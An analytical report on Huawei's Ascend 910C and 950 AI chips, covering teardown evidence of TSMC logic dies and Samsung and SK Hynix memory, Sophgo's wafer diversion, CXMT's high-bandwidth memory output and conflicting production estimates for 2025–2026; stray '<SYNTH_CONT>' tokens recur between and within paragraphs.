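TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, announced on 25 August 2025 that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses. In early October it told Bloomberg that it had found foreign parts in "multiple samples". It concluded that TSMC had made the logic dies. It found HBM2E memory from Samsung in one sample and from SK Hynix in another, so it had opened at least two chips, though it did not say how many in total.

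TechInsights gave its detailed analyses to subscribers. Its public statement named the manufacturers but did not include the measurements. A laboratory can tell SMIC's chips from TSMC's because the two foundries' processes produce different dimensions in the silicon. For example, the gate pitch of SMIC's N+2 process differs by 6 nm from that of TSMC's N6, which is closely related to TSMC's 7 nm process.

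TSMC's reply is better public evidence than the statement itself, because TSMC had good reason to deny the finding but accepted it and disputed only when the dies were made. The company said the 910C appeared to contain dies that TechInsights had already analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", and that it had since stopped making and shipping them. The memory makers said less, but neither disputed who made the memory. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it complied with American rules and had no business with the companies named in them.

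A single 910C with TSMC dies disproves the claim that all 910Cs are made entirely in China, but a handful of them can't show what share of 910Cs contain TSMC dies. If a fraction s of all units had SMIC dies, the chance that n randomly chosen units would all have TSMC dies is (1 − s)ⁿ. If SMIC supplied half the output, there would be a 25% chance of finding TSMC dies in both of two units, so two such results are compatible with an even split. Rejecting an even split at the usual 95% level would take five TSMC results in a row, and showing that SMIC's share was below a tenth would take 29.

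The samples weren't random either. TechInsights had its first 910C by August 2025, early in mass production, when Huawei still had plenty of TSMC dies. Units from 2026 could contain different parts.

### How TSMC came to make Huawei's dies

Sophgo is a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining equipment. According to a letter to BIS from the US House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei.

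Reports at the time said that SMIC made the 910B. The first public sign that they were wrong or incomplete came on 22 October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) cited unnamed people who said that TechInsights had opened at least one of Huawei's AI accelerators and found a 910B chip made by TSMC. BIS officials had met TSMC executives in the middle of that month to discuss the company's supply chain.

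Sophgo only had to order the compute die. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* doubted the allegation, arguing that Huawei could not pass off such a complex product as an intermediary's own design, but it was describing the complexity of the complete package, including the memory and input/output die.

Huawei said it "has never launched the 910B chip" (Taipei Times, 2024). This may be true only of the name, since Huawei's own paper doesn't use the letters B or C. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and, Evertiq reports, said it had sent TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it. The denial is hard to reconcile with the account of unnamed sources, who told Reuters that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025).

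TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025 the department added Sophgo to the Entity List.

The department also investigated TSMC. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, and its own records may show that, since the customer was Sophgo. It adds in its annual report for 2025 that a foundry may be unable to verify independently the features on which export controls depend. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made the design for any company with its headquarters in China, because it was for AI. His argument doesn't depend on what TSMC knew about Huawei, and it seems stronger than TSMC's. TSMC may not have been able to measure the finished chip's speed, but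 it knew the size of the die, and few products outside data centres need 665 mm² of logic.

The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the offending transactions, or $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. In 2023 BIS settled with Seagate for $300 million over more than $1.1 billion of disk drives shipped to Huawei, about 27% of the drives' value. At the same proportion, TSMC would pay roughly $136 million.

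TSMC had received no publicly known penalty by August 2026. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but eight months later the committee wrote that TSMC "faces a potential $1 billion penalty". According to TSMC's annual report, the company told the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have gone to a restricted entity, and has cooperated since. The report lists only one material legal proceeding, a patent dispute.

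For two years after Sophgo's orders stopped, TSMC could still use the kind of check they had passed, examining certain Chinese designs and deciding for itself whether they fell outside the controls. This ended in November 2026. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Under the new rules, TSMC has told its staff to halt orders at 16 nm and below from the affected customers unless the customers obtain American licences. It also checks owners, packaging companies and shipping routes more closely, including for orders that arrive through intermediaries in Taiwan, Europe or the United States.

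### How many dies Huawei received

Heim estimated that nearly three million chips matched Sophgo's design and thought they had probably gone to Huawei. Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million. An earlier report, covered by Tom's Hardware, estimated two million. The House committee's letter also refers to "millions" of dies, but both that figure and the $500 million come from SemiAnalysis, so the letter doesn't independently confirm either.

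The quantity and the value are at least consistent with each other. If a wafer holds 80 dies of this size, 2.9 million dies would need at least 36,000 wafers, and $500 million would cover a price of up to about $13,800 per wafer. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, Sophgo would have bought 50,000 wafers and received 58 usable dies from each, a yield of 73%. If it received two million dies instead, the yield would be 50%.

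A stock of finished logic dies kept for later packaging is called a die bank. This one held 2.9 million dies, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs if Huawei used none for 910Bs and lost none in packaging. At the 18% yield worked out earlier, or 14 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed 207,000 wafers to make as many. That is more than ten months of China's entire output of 7 nm and 5 nm-class wafers, if Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 a month is right. If Huawei could also sell dies with one faulty core switched off, matching the stock would take about five months of that output.

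Patel and colleagues expected the die bank to run out by about June 2026. Their shipment estimates are consistent with that. They estimate Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. At two dies per 910C and one per other unit, those shipments used between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. Even if TSMC had made all of them, at least 700,000 dies would have been left in the bank at the end of 2025, before accounting for packaging losses.

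Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had enough foreign memory left for roughly 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, which would need 860,000 dies. That brings the three-year total to between 2.8 and 3.1 million dies, almost exactly the size of the die bank. If packaging ruined a tenth of the dies, Huawei would have needed a further 200,000 to 500,000 from SMIC. These estimates come from different models and none is precise, but they are consistent with SMIC having made only a small part of the logic in any year's 910Cs. The House committee was therefore probably premature when it said in December 2025 that China would now have to rely on domestic production of the chip.

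### The evidence for SMIC dies

Several reports say Huawei used SMIC dies in the 910C, although it didn't need them in large numbers. In March 2025, TrendForce, relaying the technology site Wccftech, wrote that SMIC and TSMC both made 7 nm dies for the 910C and that TSMC made most of them. Patel and colleagues also include dies from both foundries in their shipment figures. Neither account describes a teardown that found SMIC silicon in a 910C.

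Tom's Hardware has published photographs of a 910B die that SMIC allegedly made. The photographed die has fewer cores than the 2019 Ascend 910 and differs from it in other clear ways. These differences prove that Huawei redesigned the die, but they are weak evidence that SMIC made it, because TSMC also made 910B dies. Identifying SMIC as the maker would require comparing the photographed die with a 910B known to come from TSMC.

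The highest estimate of SMIC's output is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article it appears in. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, though some of these chips would go unfinished for lack of memory. That is close to 2.5 million dies, while the year's shipments needed only about 1.5 million. Yet they write that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been "much lower" without the TSMC die bank. For 2025, both statements can be true only if many of SMIC's dies came too late in the year to use, or if the production figure includes dies from TSMC.

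At least some 910Cs probably contain SMIC dies. SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips for Huawei's phones in volume, and Huawei had good reason to test a second source before the first ran out. The share of 910Cs with SMIC dies is unknown.

### Four meanings of "domestic"

Whether the 910C is a domestic chip depends on which step one has in mind.

| Meaning | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed in China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
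| Assembled in China | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Logic made in China | No confirmed case | TSMC in the samples opened; SMIC's share unknown | SMIC's share probably higher, but unconfirmed |
| Memory made in China | No confirmed case | Samsung and SK Hynix in the samples opened | No, in Epoch AI's model |

HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, designed the 910C. Nobody suggests that TSMC did more than make the dies, or that Sophgo did more than order them.

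The claim that the 910C was assembled in China is an inference. Sophgo bought wafers rather than finished chips, so someone still had to cut them into dies and join the dies in pairs with Korean memory. Huawei works with packaging partners in China, and sending the dies abroad again would have exposed them to the export controls that Sophgo's purchase had just evaded.

The source of the 910C's logic dies changes from year to year partly because Huawei is using up a stockpile of TSMC dies that it can't replenish. As the stockpile shrinks, SMIC should make a larger share of the logic dies in new 910Cs.

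The 910C may never meet the last meaning. Epoch AI assigns the remaining Samsung stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 to the 910Cs built in 2026, because the old HBM2E doesn't suit the newer 950DT. It assigns Chinese-made HBM to the 950DT. A 910C built in 2026 could therefore combine Chinese logic dies with Korean memory that is several years old.

The House committee wrote in December 2025 that the evidence suggested the chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea". That is correct for the logic and memory in the samples TechInsights opened, but the chip was designed, and probably packaged, in China.

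Besides its 384 Ascends, a CloudMatrix384 contains 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng processors and 448 switch chips. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes the switches, on orders placed through shell companies, and that it has also made Huawei's data-centre processors, some on its 5 nm process. If they are right, SMIC can use more of its wafers for Ascend dies.

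## High-bandwidth memory as the limit on output

Extra logic dies help Huawei only if it has memory to package with them. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that memory would soon limit Ascend production more than SMIC's wafer supply would. As evidence, they noted that China had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

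Their argument holds even if SMIC does much worse than they assumed. They expected Chinese-made memory to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. At the 18% yield worked out earlier, one SMIC wafer gives enough good dies for seven 910Cs, so making 300,000 in a year would take about 3,600 wafers a month. That is about a fifth of China's advanced wafer output, even on Nikkei's low figure. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, wafers would limit its output more than memory only if it received a smaller share than that.

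### How manufacturers build a stack

The DRAM dies in an HBM stack sit on a base die, and vertical wiring through the silicon connects them. The memory maker etches deep holes into each DRAM wafer and fills them with copper. It glues the wafer to a carrier for support, grinds it down to a few tens of micrometres and cuts it into dies. Then it stacks eight or more dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps.

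High-bandwidth memory is fast because each stack has many connections. An HBM2E stack, the kind in the 910C, has 1,024 data lines. Each line carries only about 3.1 gigabits per second, but together they deliver 400 gigabytes per second. The 910C has eight stacks, for a total of 3.2 terabytes per second.

Stacking also multiplies losses, because one bad layer spoils the good ones bonded to it. If each layer survives with probability p, an eight-layer stack works with probability p⁸. At 98% per layer, 85% of stacks work, but at 90% only 43% do. A company that makes DRAM well can therefore still struggle to make HBM.

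### Why generating text needs bandwidth

A language model answers a question in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the prompt together. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For every new token, it has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far.

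The 910C's cores can perform about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while its memory delivers 3.2 trillion bytes per second, so the cores need about 470 operations per byte to stay busy. During decode for a single user, the chip uses each one-byte weight for only one multiplication and one addition. At two operations per byte, it uses less than 0.5% of its arithmetic capacity. During prefill, it can apply each weight to every token of the prompt, so a 1,000-token prompt provides 2,000 operations per byte.

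Operators narrow the gap by generating answers for many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once for all of them. In this simplified calculation, about 235 simultaneous users would keep the 910C's arithmetic units and memory equally busy. But the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each user, and the cache grows as the conversation gets longer. In Huawei's CloudMatrix384 tests, a 910C processed prompts more than three times as fast as it generated text.

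### The stock bought before the December 2024 rules

Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if Huawei got every stack and ruined none.

Buyers had months of warning from American officials and the press before BIS announced the HBM controls. By the same estimate, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the four weeks between the announcement and the compliance deadline, enough for 875,000 910Cs. Samsung had memory to sell because it had failed to win orders from Western makers of AI chips. Its Chinese customers passed the stacks on to Huawei. BIS's density limit covered HBM2E, which explains the rush to buy it, although Patel and colleagues describe the new controls as covering only more advanced memory.

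Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million, so its model is not an independent check on that number. It does allow for losses and for other buyers. It assumes that 80% of the stacks reached Huawei and that 80% of packages survived assembly:

| | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Stock from before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, four stacks each | 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, eight stacks each | 6.1 |
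| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The memory in the last line is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to the 430,000 mentioned earlier because it assumes smuggled memory went into some of the 910Cs built in 2025, which left more of the stock for 2026. Under the two 80% assumptions, the whole stock would have supported about 1.04 million 910Cs, well short of 1.6 million.

In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its stock of foreign memory during 2026. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out sooner, by the end of 2025. Their higher shipment estimates may account for much of the difference. If every Ascend they count in 2024 and 2025 had used memory from the stock, then at Epoch AI's loss rates Huawei would have entered 2026 with enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. That is an extreme case, because Huawei must have built many of the 2024 chips before Samsung's December shipments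 arrived. Epoch AI's later date is therefore more plausible, though both dates come from models rather than an inventory.

### How far CXMT has got

CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of revenue, but its HBM business is very small. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, found that ordinary memory accounted for roughly 99% of its revenue in 2025. They used the filings for CXMT's stock-market listing to estimate how many wafers it devotes to HBM, and forecast the next three years. Epoch AI uses their HBM figures in its own model.

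| End of year | HBM wafers per month | All DRAM wafers per month | HBM share | HBM wafers behind that year's finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% | about 110,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% | about 385,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% | about 725,000 |

The last column assumes that capacity grows steadily through each year and, following Epoch AI, that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it. Most of the increase planned for 2026 comes too late to affect that year's chips. A factory that starts 30,000 wafers a month would start 360,000 in a year, but the Ascends finished in 2026 would use memory from fewer than 120,000.

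Patel and colleagues calculated that CXMT could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half its DRAM wafer capacity, but in September 2025 it had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary lines. CXMT also has a commercial reason to convert them slowly. A worldwide memory shortage pushed its operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, and according to Wang and colleagues, ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM. Their forecast assumes that the government will press CXMT to make HBM anyway.

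Reports from the second half of 2026 suggest that CXMT has moved quickly to a newer generation of HBM but is behind on quantity. Zuhair had earlier reported in *China’s CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* that the company had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation after HBM2E, and planned to offer the faster HBM3E by 2027. The HBM3 project then slipped to the second half of 2026, according to Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. On 31 August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was already making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, a trial stage in which a factory makes chips before proving the process, and said mass production could follow in 2027.

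In the most detailed account, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026), two people familiar with the matter said that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months and said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E. By then, Samsung was selling HBM4 and had shipped samples of HBM4E.

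At a yield of 25%, a CXMT wafer produces just over a third as much usable memory as an SK Hynix wafer with the same number of dies. The forecast 30,000 wafers a month would then produce about as much as 11,000 SK Hynix wafers. Fairly small differences in the yield of each layer could explain the gap. If the figures refer to finished eight-layer stacks and all the losses occur in stacking, each layer survives 84% of the time at CXMT and 96% at SK Hynix. Reuters defines yield as the share of "chips" that meet specifications, which could mean single dies. In that case, an even smaller share of the silicon ends up in a working stack.

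No report gives the number of wafers CXMT starts for HBM, so it can't be compared directly with the forecast. But Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 includes 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the Ascend 950 that uses HBM, with memory from CXMT and the smaller maker XMC. In the configuration Epoch AI assumes, those chips need 960,000 working stacks even if packaging ruins none. Given the five-month lag, the makers would have had to start the wafers for those stacks by the end of July. That is hard to reconcile with CXMT preparing for "limited" HBM3E production in late October, unless it had been making plenty of HBM3 in the meantime. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) said that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. The 240,000 estimate therefore looks too high for 2026, though CXMT could still catch up with the forecast in 2027.

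### Other makers and other buyers

XMC adds little for now. Epoch AI assumes it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, may become more important. It already bonds wafers to make flash, and Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* cites a Nikkei report that half the capacity of YMTC's new plant will go to DRAM. YMTC is also expected to assemble HBM with local partners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warns that assembly could limit HBM supply even if the Chinese makers produce suitable DRAM dies.

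Huawei also has to compete for these companies' output. CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own AI chips, so Epoch AI lowers its estimate of Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028. If CXMT kept to the forecast, the number of memory wafers for Huawei's chips would still increase almost sixfold over those two years. Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

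### Two memories for the Ascend 950

Huawei has responded by making two versions of the Ascend 950, one for each stage of answering a question. Both use the same pair of logic dies, which are smaller than the 910C's. The 950PR has slower memory and mainly processes prompts. The 950DT has HBM and generates the answers. An operator with both can process a prompt on the 950PR and pass the resulting KV cache to the 950DT.

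| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read all its memory once | Probable type of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 40 ms | HBM2E |
| 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 80 ms | Similar to LPDDR |
| 950DT | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 36 ms | HBM3 or better |
| 960DT, due in early 2027 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 30 ms | HBM |

The 950PR is a poor choice for generating text because it reads its memory slowly. A model that filled the memory would have to be read in full for each token, which would limit the chip to 12.5 tokens per second for any one user. The 950DT could produce nearly 28. The difference matters much less for processing prompts, because a prompt of a few hundred tokens is enough to keep either chip's cores busy. Each chip can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the 950PR needs 625 operations for each byte it reads and the 950DT needs 250.

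Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a custom design and doesn't identify its maker. Epoch AI infers that it resembles LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, which CXMT was already making in quantity at the start of 2026. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT may have designed something between LPDDR and HBM for Huawei. Either way, the 950PR lets Huawei sell more chips without HBM. Huawei reportedly planned 750,000 of these chips for 2026, half of Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascends that year. At the yield assumed earlier for the 950's dies, making them would take only about 2,500 SMIC wafers a month.

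Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for serving leading models at scale or training them with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a great deal of text. Splitting the work answers only part of that objection, because it frees the HBM chips from processing prompts but the number of 950DTs still limits how much text Huawei's customers can generate.

The 950DT also uses HBM more sparingly than the 910C. Huawei lists it with either 96 or 144 GB, both at the same bandwidth. Epoch AI expects the chips shipped in 2026 to have 96 GB, in four 24 GB stacks. That is half as many stacks as in a 910C, but each has to be much faster, so the older HBM2E is too slow.

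Nobody outside Huawei seems to know who makes the DRAM dies in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei sells the memory under its own name, HiZQ 2.0, and Downing notes that it doesn't name a source. The draft programme for ISSCC, a chip-design conference in February 2027, includes a Huawei paper on its own HBM design, according to the Japanese technology site すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). Huawei would still need DRAM dies to build that design, and these could come from CXMT, XMC or abroad.

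### Prices and illicit supply

In September 2026, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20–50% above what it had quoted customers two months earlier. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. This is good evidence that memory is scarce, but export controls are only part of the cause, because DRAM prices were rising sharply everywhere.

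Some foreign HBM still reaches China illegally. Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers increasingly bought it through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information, which reported that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM. A broker in Shenzhen said one unit of HBM3E now cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars in China a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, over 40% of the card's price.

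Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules. The Information found the full extent of the trade unclear, and the technology site TechRadar noted that The Information's report relied on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes or seizures. The report shows that a market exists and gives rough prices, but it does not show how many Ascends the market supplies.

Epoch AI estimates that memory smuggled in 2026 could supply 80,000 950DTs, about 5% of all the Ascends it expects that year, but calls the estimate "highly speculative" and says readers should treat it as a scenario. It starts from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, treats the excess as smuggling and converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24 GB stack. That is in line with the broker's price from a year earlier. At $4,000 per stack, the same revenue would represent less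 than a tenth as much memory. The distributors may have charged far less than a street broker does, but the choice of price alone could change the result several times over. Patel and colleagues believed by September 2025 that one smuggling channel had closed, since the revenue of the companies involved had returned to normal, though they didn't rule out others.

Huawei will soon need more HBM per chip. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, will have 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the smaller 950DT. The old stockpile's 13 million stacks held 208 million gigabytes, enough for only about 720,000 such chips even if the memory were fast enough. According to Stan's summary, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company can legally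 sell to China.

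## How many Ascend 910C chips have been made

The supply of memory and logic dies limits how many Ascends Huawei can build. Huawei doesn't publish how many it has built, but estimates suggest a total of roughly a million 910Cs by the end of 2026. The figures for 2025 alone range from under 200,000 Ascends to 812,000, but they aren't directly comparable. Some sources count dies and others packages, some count only the 910C and others every Ascend model, and several of the best-known figures are production plans.

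### The main estimates

The lowest figure comes from the US government. On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told a House subcommittee hearing on the bureau's budget (Nimitz Tech, 2025) that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". According to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, Kessler expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China, and warned against taking comfort in the number. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" Ascends, although Kessler had given that number as an upper limit.

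In September 2025, Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" and estimated four times as many. Later that month, Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with Huawei's plans, reported a target of about 600,000 910Cs for 2026, roughly double the 2025 level (carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*).

IDC, a market research firm whose reports Reuters has seen, provides the figures for completed sales. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's total for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives its total for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI has modelled Huawei's output for 2026 and cites a Wall Street Journal report on how many chips Huawei expects to ship.

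| Date | Source | Period | What it counts | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kessler | 2025 | Ascend production capacity | 200,000 or fewer | Government assessment, method unstated |
| Sept 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 2024 | Ascend units shipped | 507,000 | Supply-chain model |
| Sept 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 2025 | Ascend units shipped | 805,000, of which 653,000 are 910Cs | Same model, part forecast |
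| Sept 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | Forecast of CXMT's output |
| Sept 2025 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | 2025 | 910C units; Ascend dies | About 300,000; up to 1 million | Huawei's plans, from unnamed people |
| Sept 2025 | Bloomberg, in Gulf News | 2026 | 910C units; Ascend dies | About 600,000; up to 1.6 million | Huawei's plans, from unnamed people |
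| 2026 | IDC, in The Decoder | 2025 | Huawei AI chips shipped in China | 812,000 | Market research |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 2025 | Ascend units produced | 800,000 | Estimate |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 2026 | Ascend units produced | 1.5 million, of which 430,000 are 910Cs | Model of memory supply |
| 2026 or earlier | Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | 2026 | Ascend units shipped | 1.5 million | Huawei's expectation |
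| Oct 2026 | IDC, in TechNode | Jan–June 2026 | Huawei AI chips shipped in China | 572,000 | Market research |

### Why the figures differ

Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies for 2026 would fill 700,000 packages, fewer than half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million units. The 600,000 910Cs in the plan need 1.2 million dies. The other 400,000 dies were for 100,000 units of a newer chip, apparently the Ascend 950DT, which Bloomberg's sources described as having four dies.

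Ascend 950PRs, the version without HBM, account for nearly all of the gap between 700,000 and 1.5 million. Bloomberg's sources spoke of only two types of chip, and the 950PR doesn't seem to be one of them. Without it, Epoch AI's total is 750,000. Bloomberg and Epoch AI therefore roughly agree on how many chips with HBM Huawei would make in 2026, though they divide them differently between the 910C and the 950DT. They also disagree about the 950DT's design. Epoch AI gives it two logic dies, while Bloomberg's sources may have also counted smaller input and output dies, which seem to sit beside the logic dies in a purported photograph of the 950PR.

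Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 for 2025 covers only the 910C. Huawei had told customers it could sell them 200,000 by the end of the year, and it reserved about 100,000 more for its cloud business and possibly some state projects. SemiAnalysis's comparable figure is 653,000, more than twice as many. The gap is proportionally smaller when measured in dies. If every Ascend other than the 910C had one logic die, the shipments in SemiAnalysis's model would have used about 1.46 million dies, compared with at most 1 million in Huawei's plan.

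Patel and colleagues give several totals for 2025. They expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascends, the only total that refers to chips customers could buy. They write that the number would have been 1,175,000 with enough memory for all the available logic dies. They also expected SMIC alone to make logic for about 1.5 million chips, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,175,000 figure.

Kessler's figure may leave out foreign dies, since "production capacity" could mean the number of chips SMIC's factories could support without the stock of TSMC dies. At two dies per chip, 200,000 chips would need 400,000 SMIC dies, or about 27% of the dies in SemiAnalysis's shipment figures for 2025. That would fit the earlier finding that SMIC probably made only a small part of the 910C's logic. Bloomberg's totals, by contrast, explicitly include dies in Huawei's inventory, and SemiAnalysis counts dies from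 both foundries. BIS may instead have picked up Huawei's sales plan, since Huawei also offered 200,000 910Cs to outside customers. Kessler's quoted words don't show which explanation is right. But a subcommittee asking how many AI chips China could make would naturally have understood the answer as Huawei's whole output, and the figure was badly wrong as a measure of that.

### What happened in 2025

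IDC's count of 812,000 Huawei chips is less than 1% above the SemiAnalysis forecast and four times Kessler's upper limit. By IDC's figures, Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of the year, so it had passed Kessler's limit of 200,000 no later than three weeks after he testified.

IDC's number is better evidence than a forecast, but it doesn't directly measure production. It covers shipments in China, and the press summaries omit how IDC gathers its data and which Ascend models it counts. Some of the chips Huawei shipped in early 2025 must have been packaged in 2024. The delay between production and shipment should be fairly short, though, because customers wanted more chips than Huawei could supply, so it had little reason to hold finished ones back.

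The 910C's share of the 812,000 is much less certain. If 300,000 were 910Cs, as Huawei had planned, and the rest were single-die chips, Huawei would have needed 1.11 million dies. That is about a tenth more than the maximum Bloomberg's sources gave, an acceptable difference for figures of this kind. SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000 would also fit within IDC's total. IDC can therefore confirm the number of Ascends, but not how many were 910Cs.

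The timing of the shipments suggests that 653,000 is somewhat high. According to Gulf News, Huawei struggled to ship 910Cs for much of 2025 and improved output meaningfully only over the summer. Many of the 300,000 or more chips it shipped before July were therefore probably 910Bs, but SemiAnalysis's figures imply only 152,000 Ascends other than 910Cs for the whole year. If two-thirds of the first-half shipments were 910Bs, no more than about 610,000 of the year's chips could have been 910Cs. Because output improved over the summer, Huawei may also have beaten its original plan of 300,000, although Bloomberg's sources still used that figure as the baseline at the end of September.

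### Epoch AI's 1.5 million for 2026

Epoch AI estimates how many Ascends each kind of memory available to Huawei could supply in 2026, converting the previous estimates of smuggling and Chinese HBM into numbers of chips. The last column below shows what the total would be if one part were half as large and the others stayed the same.

| Part of the total | Units | Main basis | Total if this part is halved |
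|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, without HBM | 750,000 | Huawei's plan, as reported by Tom's Hardware | 1,125,000 |
| 910C, from the remaining foreign HBM | 280,000 | Estimated stock, Huawei's share and packaging losses | 1,360,000 |
| 910C, from stock that smuggled memory freed up in 2025 | 150,000 | Distributors' excess revenue at $15 per gigabyte | 1,425,000 |
| 950DT, with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | Forecast of CXMT's HBM wafers | 1,380,000 |
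| 950DT, with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Distributors' excess revenue at $15 per gigabyte | 1,460,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | | |

Two assumptions about the timing of Chinese HBM affect the total most. They are that CXMT's capacity grows gradually and that there is a five-month lag between memory wafer and finished chip. Without them, the 2026 estimate for 950DTs made with Chinese HBM would rise from 240,000 to 960,000, and the total would rise to 2.2 million. Some such adjustment is clearly right, because a factory that expands in December can't supply chips for the preceding summer. A more realistic change, shortening the lag from five months to three, would add about 70,000 chips.

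The number of 950PRs is the most important assumption that could easily be wrong. These chips make up half the total, and Epoch AI takes their number from a report of what Huawei planned. Epoch AI checks that CXMT made enough low-power DRAM for hundreds of thousands of them, but that doesn't show that Huawei built them. Epoch AI also notes that its total closely matches the Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million, but the Journal's figure is also what Huawei expected to ship. If both reports reflect the same company plan, their agreement is weak evidence of actual output.

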